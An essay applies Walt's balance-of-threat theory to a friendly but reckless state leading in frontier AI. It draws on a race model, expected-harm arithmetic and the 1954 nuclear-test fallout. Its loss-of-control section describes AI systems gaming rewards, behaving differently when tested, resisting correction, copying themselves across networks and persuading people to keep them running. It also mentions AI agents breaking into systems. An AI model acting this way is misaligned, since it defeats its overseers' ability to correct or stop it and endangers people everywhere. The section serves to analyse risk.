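# Reckless AI development by a leading state as a threat without hostile intent

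## Balance-of-threat theory and how a well-meaning state can endanger others

Balance-of-threat theory is an account of why states form alliances. The American political scientist Stephen Walt proposed it in a 1985 article, "Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power", and developed it in his 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*. On this theory, states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the most powerful one. How threatening a state looks depends on its strength, how near it is, what its forces can do and what it appears to want.

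That last element is hard to apply when a state can do enormous harm without wanting to. Artificial intelligence (AI) may produce such a case. American companies currently lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and some researchers fear that a much stronger system could escape its makers' control and do damage across borders. A leading state that handled this danger carelessly could bring catastrophe on its own allies while wishing them well. Whether the United States is careless is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether very advanced AI would pursue the goals people intend for it. The administration, like other critics of AI regulation, points to the risk of losing ground to competitors.

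### The four sources of threat

Walt wanted to explain why the rich and capable states sided with the stronger superpower in the Cold War, which is the opposite of what power alone would predict. His teacher at Berkeley, Kenneth Waltz, had argued that states balance against power. No world government protects them, so they worry about any state that grows too strong, and weaker states "flock to the weaker side", a phrase of Waltz's that Walt quotes in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). By the figures Walt gives there, the United States produced about 40% of the world's output in 1950 and the Soviet Union 13.5%, and the Americans were also ahead at sea, in the air and in deliverable atomic weapons. Yet Britain, France, West Germany and Japan were among the states that sided with the Americans, and by the 1980s the Western bloc outproduced the Soviet one by more than three to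 one. The Second World War was similarly one-sided, with the coalition against Germany outspending it on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1.

Power, Walt concluded, is only one ingredient of threat. He names four:

- Aggregate power: a state's total resources, such as its population, its economy and its armed forces.
- Geographic proximity: how close the state is, since the ability to do harm usually falls off with distance.
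- Offensive power: the part of its strength that suits attack, for instance an army built for conquest.
- Offensive intentions: how aggressive the state appears to others.

The Soviet Union was the weaker superpower, but it was close to the states of Europe and Asia. In a Fletcher Security Review interview, *The Past Present and Future of Realism* (2024), Walt recalled that it also had a military designed for conquest and an aggressive ideology. The United States was far away and looked less hostile, which made it popular as an ally.

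Walt offered no formula for combining the four sources of threat. In a note to *Testing theories of alliance formation*, he conceded that a "balance of threats" would be hard to measure, but added that the balance of power is too. He did argue that, of two equally powerful states, the one that seems more aggressive is more threatening and more likely to drive others into alliance against it. He did not say what would happen if one of the two were only more careless.

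A threatened state has two basic choices. Balancing means acting to offset the threatening state, and the think tank Defense Priorities (2024) separates internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it finds allies. Bandwagoning means aligning with the threatening state instead, for safety or for gain. American officials of the Cold War often feared bandwagoning. Dean Acheson, for one, warned the cabinet in 1947 of what might follow if Greece fell. Walt expected balancing to be the commoner choice, and a reader's notes on the 1985 article, *Walt* (2008), quote his reasons. A state that lets a would-be master grow too strong risks its own survival, and to ally with the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". Joining the weaker side also buys a newcomer more influence. (A benevolent power may still be a clumsy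 one, and the argument about trust does not deal with that.)

Iran in 1946 illustrates the pattern in a weak state. Soviet troops stayed after the Americans and British had left, and rebel governments held Azerbaijan and the Kurdish north-west. The prime minister, Qavam, first tried to conciliate Moscow by agreeing to an oil deal and inviting three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. When this failed, he removed the communists and prepared to send troops into Azerbaijan. Some historians credit private American pressure, but Walt stresses that Washington had promised little. One American ambassador had noted that Iran could expect no "insurance policy against all dangers".

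Some weak states side with a threatening state instead of balancing against it. According to Wikisum's *Walt*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the 1987 book, Walt expected this bandwagoning from states much weaker than the threat, from states with no allies within reach, and in wars already under way. *Aliance Behavior of States in Balance of Power Theory*, a statistical study of Europe and South America from the end of the Napoleonic Wars to the start of the Second World War, found broadly the same pattern. Weaker states tended to balance less against the main threat, and the threat's nearness and the number of available allies also affected how states behaved. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller argued that states often join the stronger side because they hope to share in its winnings, whether or not they fear it, a motive Walt had underplayed.

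Walt's own examples in support of the theory include the 1991 Gulf War, when some thirty states, whose combined economic output was perhaps a hundred times Iraq's, joined to drive it out of Kuwait. He also cites Finland and Sweden, which gave up neutrality to join NATO against a Russia weaker than the Soviet Union had been but, in his words, "more willing to take risks". He admits that he is probably not the most objective judge. The largest case in his favour is the failure of other great powers to ally against the United States after the Cold War, but there is a rival explanation for it. *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that balancing coalitions form against dominant land powers on a continent and that the leading sea power does not usually provoke them, so there was no puzzle to explain. If so, American restraint may have had less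 to do with it than Walt supposes.

Other scholars replied that states had been balancing all along by quieter means. They called this soft balancing, which means obstructing a powerful state through diplomacy, law and economic policy without forming a military alliance. Their usual example is the opposition to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Critics object that soft balancing can look much like ordinary diplomatic disagreement. The concept is still relevant here because few of America's friends would consider a military alliance against it over AI safety.

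### Negligence, recklessness and hostile intent

Driving illustrates the difference between negligence, recklessness and hostile intent. A driver who hits a cyclist because he never has his brakes checked is negligent, since he fails to take reasonable care over a danger to others, whether or not he has noticed it. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend because he is late for work is reckless, since he knowingly runs a serious risk of harming others but does not want to harm them. A driver who steers at the cyclist on purpose has hostile intent.

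Knowledge of the danger separates recklessness from simple oversight. A driver with bad brakes is reckless if he takes the car out after a mechanic has told him they are failing. Likewise, a government that presses on after reading its own scientists' warnings has less of an excuse than one that never thought about the danger, which may be guilty of negligence at most.

The cyclist's injuries may be the same in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. The threat of punishment might stop the driver who aims at the cyclist. The driver with bad brakes needs an inspection, and the one who is late for work might need only an earlier start, or an assurance that he won't lose his job if he arrives at ten past nine.

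### Loss of control

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' wishes in ways the developers cannot stop. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a system.

Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen. Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which they reward behaviour that looks like what they want. The reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues cite, among other evidence, the AI agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026. Reward also shapes what a system does without revealing why, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. Testing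 may not catch this, since frontier systems can frequently tell that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they are.

The next step in the argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and power, and with no one able to switch the system off. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction. It could copy itself across the internet, as computer viruses do, or persuade people to leave it running. To illustrate how it could do harm without hostility, Rendall and colleagues borrow the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who floods an anthill for a hydroelectric scheme but bears ants no ill will. A catastrophe could therefore happen without malice from either the government that permitted the AI project or the machine.

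Such harm would reach allies and enemies alike. Borders would not stop copies of an AI system from spreading across networks, and a system seeking computing power or energy would have no reason to spare an ally's supply. A treaty with the country where the system originated would offer no protection. Distance, which did much to make American power tolerable during the Cold War, would offer very little.

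Nobody knows how likely any of this is, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to humanity's existence or that they pose none. The political scientist James Fearon asks how one can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues read this as an argument for discounting the threat, but reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine and were dangerous anyway. That seems right, but it shows only that the risk could be real, not how large it is, and much of what follows depends on its size.

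### Why a leader without ill will might run the risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that it is faster and easier to develop very capable AI without regard for its safety than to develop it safely, so a government that sees a great prize in finishing first is tempted to neglect safety. Honest disagreement about the danger adds to the risk. If ten governments or companies all mean well but each makes its own estimate of the danger, the one with the lowest estimate goes ahead and everyone lives with the result, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. People may also become complacent if early systems behave well and they take that as proof that later ones will.

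Some writers have defended racing on grounds of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and take precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would care enough to use its lead this way, and that China would not launch a preventive attack (a strike now to stop a danger expected later) before Washington could do so.

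Fear can also make a state reckless. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The fear does not have to be well founded. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

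### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this temptation. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

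The winner's safety level, *s*, then determines the outcome for every team. With probability *s* the AI works as planned, and with probability 1 − *s* there is a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI itself, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

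The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a state of affairs in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take the simplest case, where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team shaves a tiny amount ε off its safety, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. Against this, the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, and that happens at

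*s* = µ / (*en*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives 1 or more. The chance of disaster is whatever is left, 1 − *s*.

The paper also analyzes the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where all teams know each other's. The table applies the three sets of formulas to µ = 1, where the spread in skill between teams matters as much as the choice between full precautions and none.

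| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

*Chance of an AI disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues*

Less enmity means less danger in every column, and at zero enmity the danger vanishes because no team gains anything by neglecting safety. More teams generally increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Surprisingly, information also increases the danger, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a definite reason to hurry. In every row, the safest column is the left-hand one, where teams have the least information.

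The case where everyone knows everything is the most relevant to a leading state. In that case the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when barely ahead and every precaution when far enough ahead. This gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support, since a longer lead can increase safety in the model. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and does not require getting further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

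The model's creators acknowledge that it is very simple. All teams feel the same enmity, and none revises its decisions during the race. Enmity, *e*, cannot exceed 1, so the model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, an attitude expressed in the slogan "Better dead than Red". Every team also knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so the danger in the model comes only from recklessness, never from overlooking a risk. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the reasoning applies to any technology where finishing first brings a disproportionate share of the benefits and relaxing precautions speeds development.

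The model also leaves out countries with no team in the race, because it assigns payoffs only to the teams.

### How much risk a well-meaning government might accept

A hypothetical example shows the effect of leaving bystanders out of the calculation. Suppose a government with 340 million citizens, about as many as the United States has, values winning the race as highly as 5 million of its citizens' lives, and that losing control of the AI would kill all 340 million. The gamble looks worthwhile to the government until the risk of disaster reaches about 1.5%, where that risk times 340 million equals 5 million.

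If the disaster would also kill everyone in the rest of the world, a 1.5% chance of it amounts to roughly 120 million expected deaths, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. About 96% of those deaths would be of foreigners. The government in the example doesn't want to hurt them, but it left them out of its calculation, as governments often do. If it had counted every life equally, the highest risk it could have accepted would have been about 0.06%, roughly 24 times lower.

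This resembles pollution, where a factory keeps the profit and its neighbours breathe the smoke, except that a factory owner can live upwind, while the leading state's own people would die along with everyone else. That limits the risk a government that understands what it is doing would take out of selfishness alone. To accept a 10% risk of this, it would have to value winning as much as the lives of 34 million of its own citizens. It is hard to imagine a government valuing any ordinary gain in money or prestige that highly. Fear of a rival's victory might lead it to accept the risk. Otherwise, it would have to be mistaken about the risk or be relying on the lower estimates among experts who disagree.

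## Whether negligence can count as a threat in the theory

A government that risks foreigners' lives because it fears a rival or thinks the danger is small may not be hostile to them. Its allies still have to decide how threatening it is. The table applies Walt's four factors to a friendly state that leads in AI but is careless about safety.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | High | It has the most advanced AI companies, with the money and computing power behind them |
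| Geographic proximity | Hardly matters | A system that escapes over networks can reach a distant country as easily as a near one |
| Offensive power | Perhaps high, but beside the point | AI may help a state to attack others, but an accident needs no attack |
| Offensive intentions | Low | It wants neither territory nor obedience from its friends |

The table has no total because the theory doesn't weight the factors. Walt's view of the United States after the Cold War suggests how he would judge this leader, though. The United States was also extremely powerful and not very aggressive towards its friends. Walt found it striking how "half-hearted and ineffective" other states' attempts to counter its power were, as the political scientist John Ikenberry quotes him in *America Unrivaled* (2002). By the same reasoning, the careless friend would be a mild threat even if it were running a one-in-ten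 risk of killing everyone. This plainly understates the danger, but it might correctly predict what governments do, since they may overlook the danger too.

The actual leading state, the United States, may not score as low for hostile intentions as the hypothetical one. Walt's 2026 article about the United States under Donald Trump is titled *The Predatory Hegemon*. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), he wrote that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to Trump's threats. An ally that moved away from Washington in 2026 might therefore have been reacting to those threats rather than to careless AI development.

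### Walt on unintended harm

In *Taming American Power* (2005), a *Foreign Affairs* article adapted from his book of the same name, Walt wrote that even well-intentioned American policies can inadvertently harm other nations and so give them more reason to worry about American power. Washington was not trying to create a global terrorist organisation when it supported the Afghan mujahideen in the 1980s, or to get al-Qaeda to bomb Madrid when it courted Spain's support for the war in Iraq.

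Walt concluded that all states must be "somewhat concerned" about how the United States chooses to use its power. "Somewhat" seems right for his two examples, because in both al-Qaeda did the killing and had hostile intent, while American policy only gave it an opportunity. In a loss of control, the AI system would take al-Qaeda's place, and there would be no hostile group to identify before the accident. Walt also says in the article that no formal alliance had formed against the United States because it did not pose the same level of threat as Germany or the Soviet Union once had. He seems to have thought unintended harm was a reason for worry, but too weak a reason for an alliance.

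Walt came closer to treating carelessness as a danger in its own right in *American Primacy* (2002). He wrote that other states can never be entirely sure that the strongest country will use its power "wisely and well", so it will always look at least somewhat threatening. He advised American leaders to keep convincing others of their "good will, good judgment, and sense of restraint". A friendly but careless government has good will but lacks good judgment. As an example, Walt cites the cruise missiles the United States fired at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. He accepts that officials had genuine grounds, but he thinks they acted on inconclusive information and ignored how eager to use force they would appear. He is criticizing their judgment, which is not a separate item among his four factors.

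In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008), Walt thought hard balancing, or military opposition, was unlikely against a single dominant state unless that state began a major effort to expand, which a careless state need not do. Without a major effort to expand, he expected soft balancing, and he warned that lesser powers would find it harder to act together than when power is more evenly spread.

More recently, in *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt himself called the United States of the years after the Cold War "a rather careless and willful hegemon". He writes that its officials paid little attention to other states' concerns, embarked on misguided crusades in Afghanistan and Iraq, and opened global markets in ways that made the financial system less stable. He describes China and Russia as drawing together in response, but he attributes this to American confrontation rather than to American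 carelessness. Most of the United States' formal allies remained allied with it. This is only weak evidence about AI, however, because none of these blunders threatened the allies' survival.

### Three ways to repair the theory

One way to revise the theory is to judge threats by capability, so that a state able to destroy others would count as a threat whatever it wanted. This has some support in Kenneth Waltz's view, as Ikenberry summarises it, that nothing restrains a lone superpower, so its foreign policy becomes less disciplined and more dangerous to everyone else. That lack of discipline is close to carelessness. Judging threats by capability would also mean that governments don't have to guess at one another's motives.

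But it turns balance-of-threat theory back into the balance-of-power theory that Walt set out to correct, which has difficulty explaining the 1990s. By Ikenberry's figures, the American economy grew by 27% between 1990 and 1998, the European Union's by 15% and Japan's by 9%, and the United States came to pay for roughly 80% of the world's military research and development. Yet no coalition formed against it, and NATO and the US-Japan alliance grew closer. Waltz replied that the balance would return but that nobody could predict when, which makes the claim very hard to test.

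Counting only capability also treats a careful leader and a careless one alike. A narrower version would count only the capacity to cause a catastrophe by mistake, much as Walt separates offensive power from power in general. This would explain why an ally might worry about American superintelligence but not about the size of the American car industry. It still would not distinguish a careful owner of a dangerous technology from a careless one. Nor could it show what the ally feared, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could dominate all the others. Even the safest AI developer could do that, perhaps more easily than less careful ones.

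Another possibility is to widen Walt's fourth factor so that "intentions" include a willingness to endanger others. This has some merit, because a government that has read the warnings and presses on has shown how little it cares about the people it might kill. Widening the factor keeps the theory to four sources of threat and distinguishes a reckless leading state from a careful one. It also suggests why allies and rivals might disagree about the same conduct. Other states cannot observe a government's intentions directly, so they infer them from what it does and what they already believe about it. An ally may attribute a dangerous AI project to haste, while a rival suspects a bid for dominance.

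However, this repair covers only recklessness. A government that never noticed the danger is not willing to impose it, so simple negligence would still fall outside the theory. The wider definition also covers nearly every country, since any country that burns coal or has nuclear weapons knowingly exposes others to some danger. If all of them have offensive intentions, the factor no longer distinguishes the Soviet Union from Belgium. One could limit the definition to serious risks, but then the size of the danger, not the intention, would determine which countries qualify. A worried government could also no longer use Walt's theory to judge whether the other side wants something from it, which is one of the theory's more useful features.

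The remaining repair is to add carefulness as a fifth factor. A simple formula for expected harm shows what this achieves. Let *q* be the chance that a state deliberately attacks and *D* the deaths the attack would cause. Let *r* be the chance that it causes a disaster by accident and *A* the deaths from that. The expected deaths from this state are then

*q* × *D* + *r* × *A*

Walt's factors mostly concern *q* and *D*. Good intentions make *q* small but don't change *r*, so a friendly state can still be very dangerous. If an ally's AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone in a country of 60 million people, the expected loss is 600,000 lives. A hostile neighbour with a 10% chance of launching a war that would kill 6 million of them carries the same expected loss.

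This repair covers negligence as well as recklessness and still distinguishes a careless friend from an enemy, but it has two problems. The first is that a theory that gains a factor for every awkward case will eventually fit any outcome and so predict nothing. The second is that carefulness is hard to see from outside. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. How safely a company handles it must be harder still to judge. An outsider could look at the company's record of accidents, what its government did after earlier warnings, and whether anybody independent can stop a project, but would have to do so before seeing how other states react. Otherwise it is easy to reason in a circle, inferring the leader's carelessness from other states' opposition and then using it to explain that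 opposition.

Of the three, carefulness best explains the danger, but that does not mean states will respond by allying. The country of 60 million would probably treat its ally's laboratory quite differently from its neighbour's army, although it stands to lose as much from either.

### The case for calling it a risk

Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane's 1999 essay "Risk, Threat, and Security Institutions" distinguishes threats, which states meet with alliances, from risks without hostile intent, which states meet with institutions that manage them. On this account, Walt's theory needs no repair, because it concerns threats, and a friendly but careless state is a risk.

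Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, draw a similar line between threats and risks. For them, a threat comes from a foreign country with "the apparent present intent and capability to cause harm". They associate a risk with "the likelihood that an actor (or development) will commit future harm", and its size depends on the harm's probability and severity. They add that a threat usually demands a prompt and decisive response, while a risk allows a government to work on prevention over a longer period. Olaf Corry, whom they discuss, describes risks as serious harms, such as climate change, that people can govern and that do not come from a threatening "Other".

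The argument for institutions over alliances is practical. An alliance pools armies so that its members can deter or defeat an enemy. Armies are of little use against an accident in a friendly state's laboratory, because that state does not plan to attack and the AI system holds no territory to capture. Other states need to know what the laboratory is doing, agree with it on how to work safely, and hear early when something goes wrong. They can hardly do this without the friendly state's cooperation, so an institution for managing the risk has to include the state that an alliance would shut out.

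Ikenberry argued in 2002 a related point about American dominance. If the trouble was the reach of America's economy, other states might reform their own economies or institutions, but rearranging their military alliances would not help. Randall Schweller, as quoted by Haacke and Ciorciari, went further and held that balancing exists "only when the stakes concern some form of political subjugation" or the seizure of territory. By that definition, nothing a state does about an accident could count as balancing.

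This is a better account of what states would want to build than any of the repairs. It has two weaknesses when applied to a reckless AI leader, the first of which concerns time. Haacke and Ciorciari's scheme pairs hostile intent with near and fairly certain danger, and the absence of hostile intent with distant and uncertain danger. But an AI project might be a few months from a probable disaster even though nobody means any harm. That danger lacks the intent of a threat and leaves none of the time for prevention that a risk normally allows. Haacke and Ciorciari place threats and risks along one spectrum, but recklessness calls for two, one for intent and another for urgency.

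The other weakness is that recklessness, unlike an earthquake, is a choice. A government that trains a dangerous AI system after reading the warnings has officials, a budget and trading partners, so other states can put pressure on it. They may have to, because an institution that manages the leader's risks needs the leader to join, and a government that thinks it is winning a race may see no reason to. This pressure can look very much like soft balancing, even when its purpose is to bring the leader into an institution rather than to weaken the leader.

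### How an accident differs from an attack

Other states can deter a leading state from deciding to risk an AI accident, provided that they penalize that decision whether or not a disaster follows. Nobody can deter the accident itself, since diplomatic warnings will have no effect on an AI system that has escaped control.

The imaginary government with 340 million citizens, which accepted a risk of up to about 1.5% because it valued winning as highly as 5 million of their lives, shows why. Suppose other states can impose a cost on it, perhaps by restricting trade, that it minds as much as losing 2 million lives. If they impose the cost whenever it runs the risk, winning is worth only 3 million lives to it, and the highest risk it will accept falls to about 0.9%. If they threaten to impose the same cost only after a disaster, the limit remains at about 1.5%. A government that could already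 lose 340 million people has little reason to fear losing the equivalent of 2 million more. (The other states would also have to be alive to collect.)

The difference is even greater for a government that thinks the risk is zero. It expects no disaster, so it will ignore any punishment that depends on one, but it cannot ignore a penalty for the conduct itself. A reward for stopping works the same way. If the others offered one worth 2 million lives, the limit would again fall to 0.9%. Both methods require outsiders to know what the government is doing, which may be the hardest part.

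An escaped system would not spare the leader's allies, so bandwagoning loses its defensive purpose, but states may still have other reasons to do it. Allies may get access to the best AI systems, and the leader may listen to their concerns. Tony Blair, whom Walt quotes, said he wanted Britain to remain America's closest ally so that it could influence American policy. A country that depends on the leader for protection and software also has a lot to lose by complaining.

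The neighbours of a careless state may also be willing to help it by paying for safety equipment, lending inspectors or sharing research on how to control AI systems. They would not give a hostile state this help, because it could use better control of its systems against them. But a leader that gains from its neighbours' alarm has a reason to keep them alarmed. Some safety research may also make AI systems more useful, which could help the leader go faster.

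Finally, reassurance has to change. Walt recalls in *American Primacy* that the United States kept its Cold War allies confident in its commitment by holding joint exercises, sending important officials to visit, and constantly repeating its pledges. These measures were evidence of Washington's intentions, but they would not help an ally judge whether an American company could control its newest system. An ally worried about competence needs to see inspections and accident reports, and it would be further reassured if someone outside the project had the power to halt it.

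Walt proposed that Washington adopt a "buddy system" for the large-scale use of military force, under which it should usually hold back if it could not persuade at least one other major power to join in. He meant this mainly to calm fears that the United States would act alone, but it would also give another government a chance to catch a bad decision before Washington acted on it. A similar rule for AI would require the leading state to convince another government before it trained a system that might escape.

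### Four predictions

These arguments support four different predictions about what other states will do when a friendly leader is careless with a dangerous technology.

If governments count carelessness as a threat and respond as Walt expects, they will ally against the leader. They need not do so at once or in public, but some of the leader's friends should change sides or at least coordinate their opposition, and more so as the leader becomes more careless. Opposition that merely hinders Washington is not enough to show that this is happening. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, a critique in the journal *International Security*, criticizes writers on soft balancing for not considering other explanations for acts that constrain the United States. A country might oppose American AI companies to protect its own, which would not show that it fears an accident.

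If governments treat carelessness as a risk, as Wallander and Keohane would expect, they will build institutions to manage it, try to bring the leading state into them, and ask for inspections and common standards. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued for such cooperation in its 2007 yearbook, on the grounds that people everywhere share certain vulnerabilities and so an interest in dealing with them. Single governments may also hedge, which for Haacke and Ciorciari means managing the security risks that come from relations with a stronger state. A country might keep a second supplier of AI systems or harden its networks. That would reduce its dependence on the leader and limit the damage from small accidents, but would not help much in a global catastrophe.

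Walt's work gives a reason to doubt this prediction. In *Alliances in a Unipolar World*, he expected weaker states to prefer multilateral arrangements that increase their influence, and the dominant state to prefer bilateral deals or temporary coalitions that it can control more easily. In *Taming American Power*, he added that institutions restrain the United States best in areas where its lead is smaller, such as trade. World Trade Organization rulings can bind it, but it went to war in Kosovo and Iraq without authorisation from the United Nations Security Council. The United States leads in AI and increasingly treats it as a matter of national security. Other states might therefore get a formal institution that the United States complies with only when it suits.

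Governments may use force against a leading state's AI project if they think a disaster is close and see no other way to stop it. The leading state's good intentions would not rule this out, because an AI system that escaped its control would be just as deadly. SIPRI concluded that forceful efforts to eliminate risks sometimes do more damage than their imperfect results justify. An attack on a nuclear-armed state would be an extreme case.

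The last possibility is that states fail to respond adequately to the threat, which Schweller calls underbalancing. He attributes some of this to divided governments whose leaders will not take the political risks of acting. With AI there are at least three other reasons. Governments may not believe in the danger, much as they largely failed to treat the atomic bomb as a danger they all shared. They may believe in it but wait for someone else to act. Suppose that restraining the leader would benefit each of twenty countries by 3 units, but a country that did it alone would lose 10. The group would gain 60 in total and lose only 10, but the country that acted would be 7 worse off, so none would act alone. Governments may also join the race themselves, which usually makes a disaster more likely in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

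Outside observers should be able to tell these reasons for inaction apart. A government that does not believe in the danger will not prepare for it. A free-rider will say it is worried but will not sign anything that costs money. A government that has joined the race will spend heavily, but on computing power and engineers. More than one prediction can also come true at once, since countries may respond differently. A rival might build up its own forces while an ally asks for inspections and a small country waits to see who wins.

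### Five questions for each case

Five questions help to tell the predictions apart in any case where a state endangers others without meaning to.

1. Did governments see a danger? If they did not, their failure to ally against the source is no test of Walt's theory, which concerns threats that states perceive. What they knew at the time matters here, and later knowledge does not.

2. Did allies and rivals respond differently? The accident would hurt both, so a similar response suggests that they feared the accident. If only the rivals resisted, they may have been reacting to old hostility or to the leader's power. A difference could also arise because allies read careless conduct as a mistake and rivals read it as a plan.

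3. What means did they use? Military alliances and trade restrictions put pressure on the source from outside. Treaties and technical help usually need its cooperation. The choice is the best evidence of whether governments thought they were dealing with a threat or a risk, although they may simply have used whatever was available.

4. What did complaint cost? A government that depends on the source for its defence may keep quiet however frightened it is. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of indifference when speaking up would have been cheap, and a complaint is stronger evidence of fear when it was expensive.

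5. Did the source state change its conduct? If it did, the timing may show whether foreign pressure was responsible or whether its own citizens, its own scientists or a fright of its own had already persuaded it.

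## Fallout from nuclear weapons tests, 1954 to 1974

Between 1945 and 1980, five countries set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the open air to test their weapons. The weapons were meant for their enemies, but the radioactive debris, or fallout, came down on everyone, including their allies and their own citizens. The testing governments did not intend to hurt these bystanders, and several governments of affected countries objected strongly.

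### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the heavier kind, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons broke it up, producing tritium, an excellent fuel for a hydrogen bomb.

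The fireball sucked up pulverised coral, and the wind carried it east. It fell like snow on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles away, where children played in it. The United States governed these islands on behalf of the United Nations. The US Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before the much smaller tests of 1946, but this time it left them at home. It evacuated 28 American servicemen from a neighbouring atoll the day after the explosion, and the islanders a day later. Many islanders had burns and lost hair, and many children later developed thyroid tumours. The islanders returned in 1957 after the United States assured them that the atoll was safe, and left again in 1985 because they no longer believed this.

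The mistake about lithium was an honest error, or at worst negligence. The decision to fire is harder to excuse. The commanders had heard at a briefing the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable and that some were blowing towards Rongelap, but they went ahead. Afterwards the United States enlarged the danger zone around Bikini and exploded five more bombs in the same series that spring. These later tests are better described as reckless, because by then it knew what could happen.

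A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, was fishing outside the original danger zone when fallout from the test reached it. All 23 crew members had radiation sickness when they returned to port two weeks later. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from a blood transfusion.

### Japan and India object

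Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone. His statement was poorly received in Japan, where inspectors were finding radioactive tuna on other boats and destroying it by the ton. Both houses of the Japanese parliament passed resolutions calling for international control of atomic energy. A petition against hydrogen bombs began in one Tokyo ward and had gathered more than 30 million signatures by August 1955, in a country of about 90 million people.

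The Japanese government was much milder. The American occupation had ended only in 1952, and Japan relied on American troops for its defence. In April 1954 the foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, said that Japan would cooperate with the tests because the security of the free world depended on them. The following January the United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation, without admitting legal liability. The Japanese government became bolder over time. In 1957 it sent an envoy to London to ask Britain to call off its hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific, but Britain declined. Japan never threatened to leave its alliance with the United States, however, and it signed a revised security treaty in 1960. The huge protests against that treaty had more to do with fear of being dragged into an American war than with fallout.

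The Marshall Islanders had no government of their own to speak for them. They petitioned the United Nations in April 1954 to have the tests stopped or, failing that, made safer. The tests in the islands continued until 1958.

India was freer to complain, since it belonged to neither bloc. On 2 April 1954 its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" under which the nuclear powers would at least stop testing while they negotiated over the weapons. He was the first head of government to propose this. Treating the tests as a separate issue turned out to be important, because the nuclear powers could stop testing without giving up their weapons.

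### From fallout science to the treaty of 1963

Ash from the *Lucky Dragon* also gave outsiders information about the bomb that the United States had kept secret. Japanese chemists found uranium-237 in the ash, and from this the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium. Such a bomb produced far more radioactive fallout than one that relied mainly on fusion. The bomb's debris also rose into the stratosphere, where it could circle the world for months or years before coming down.

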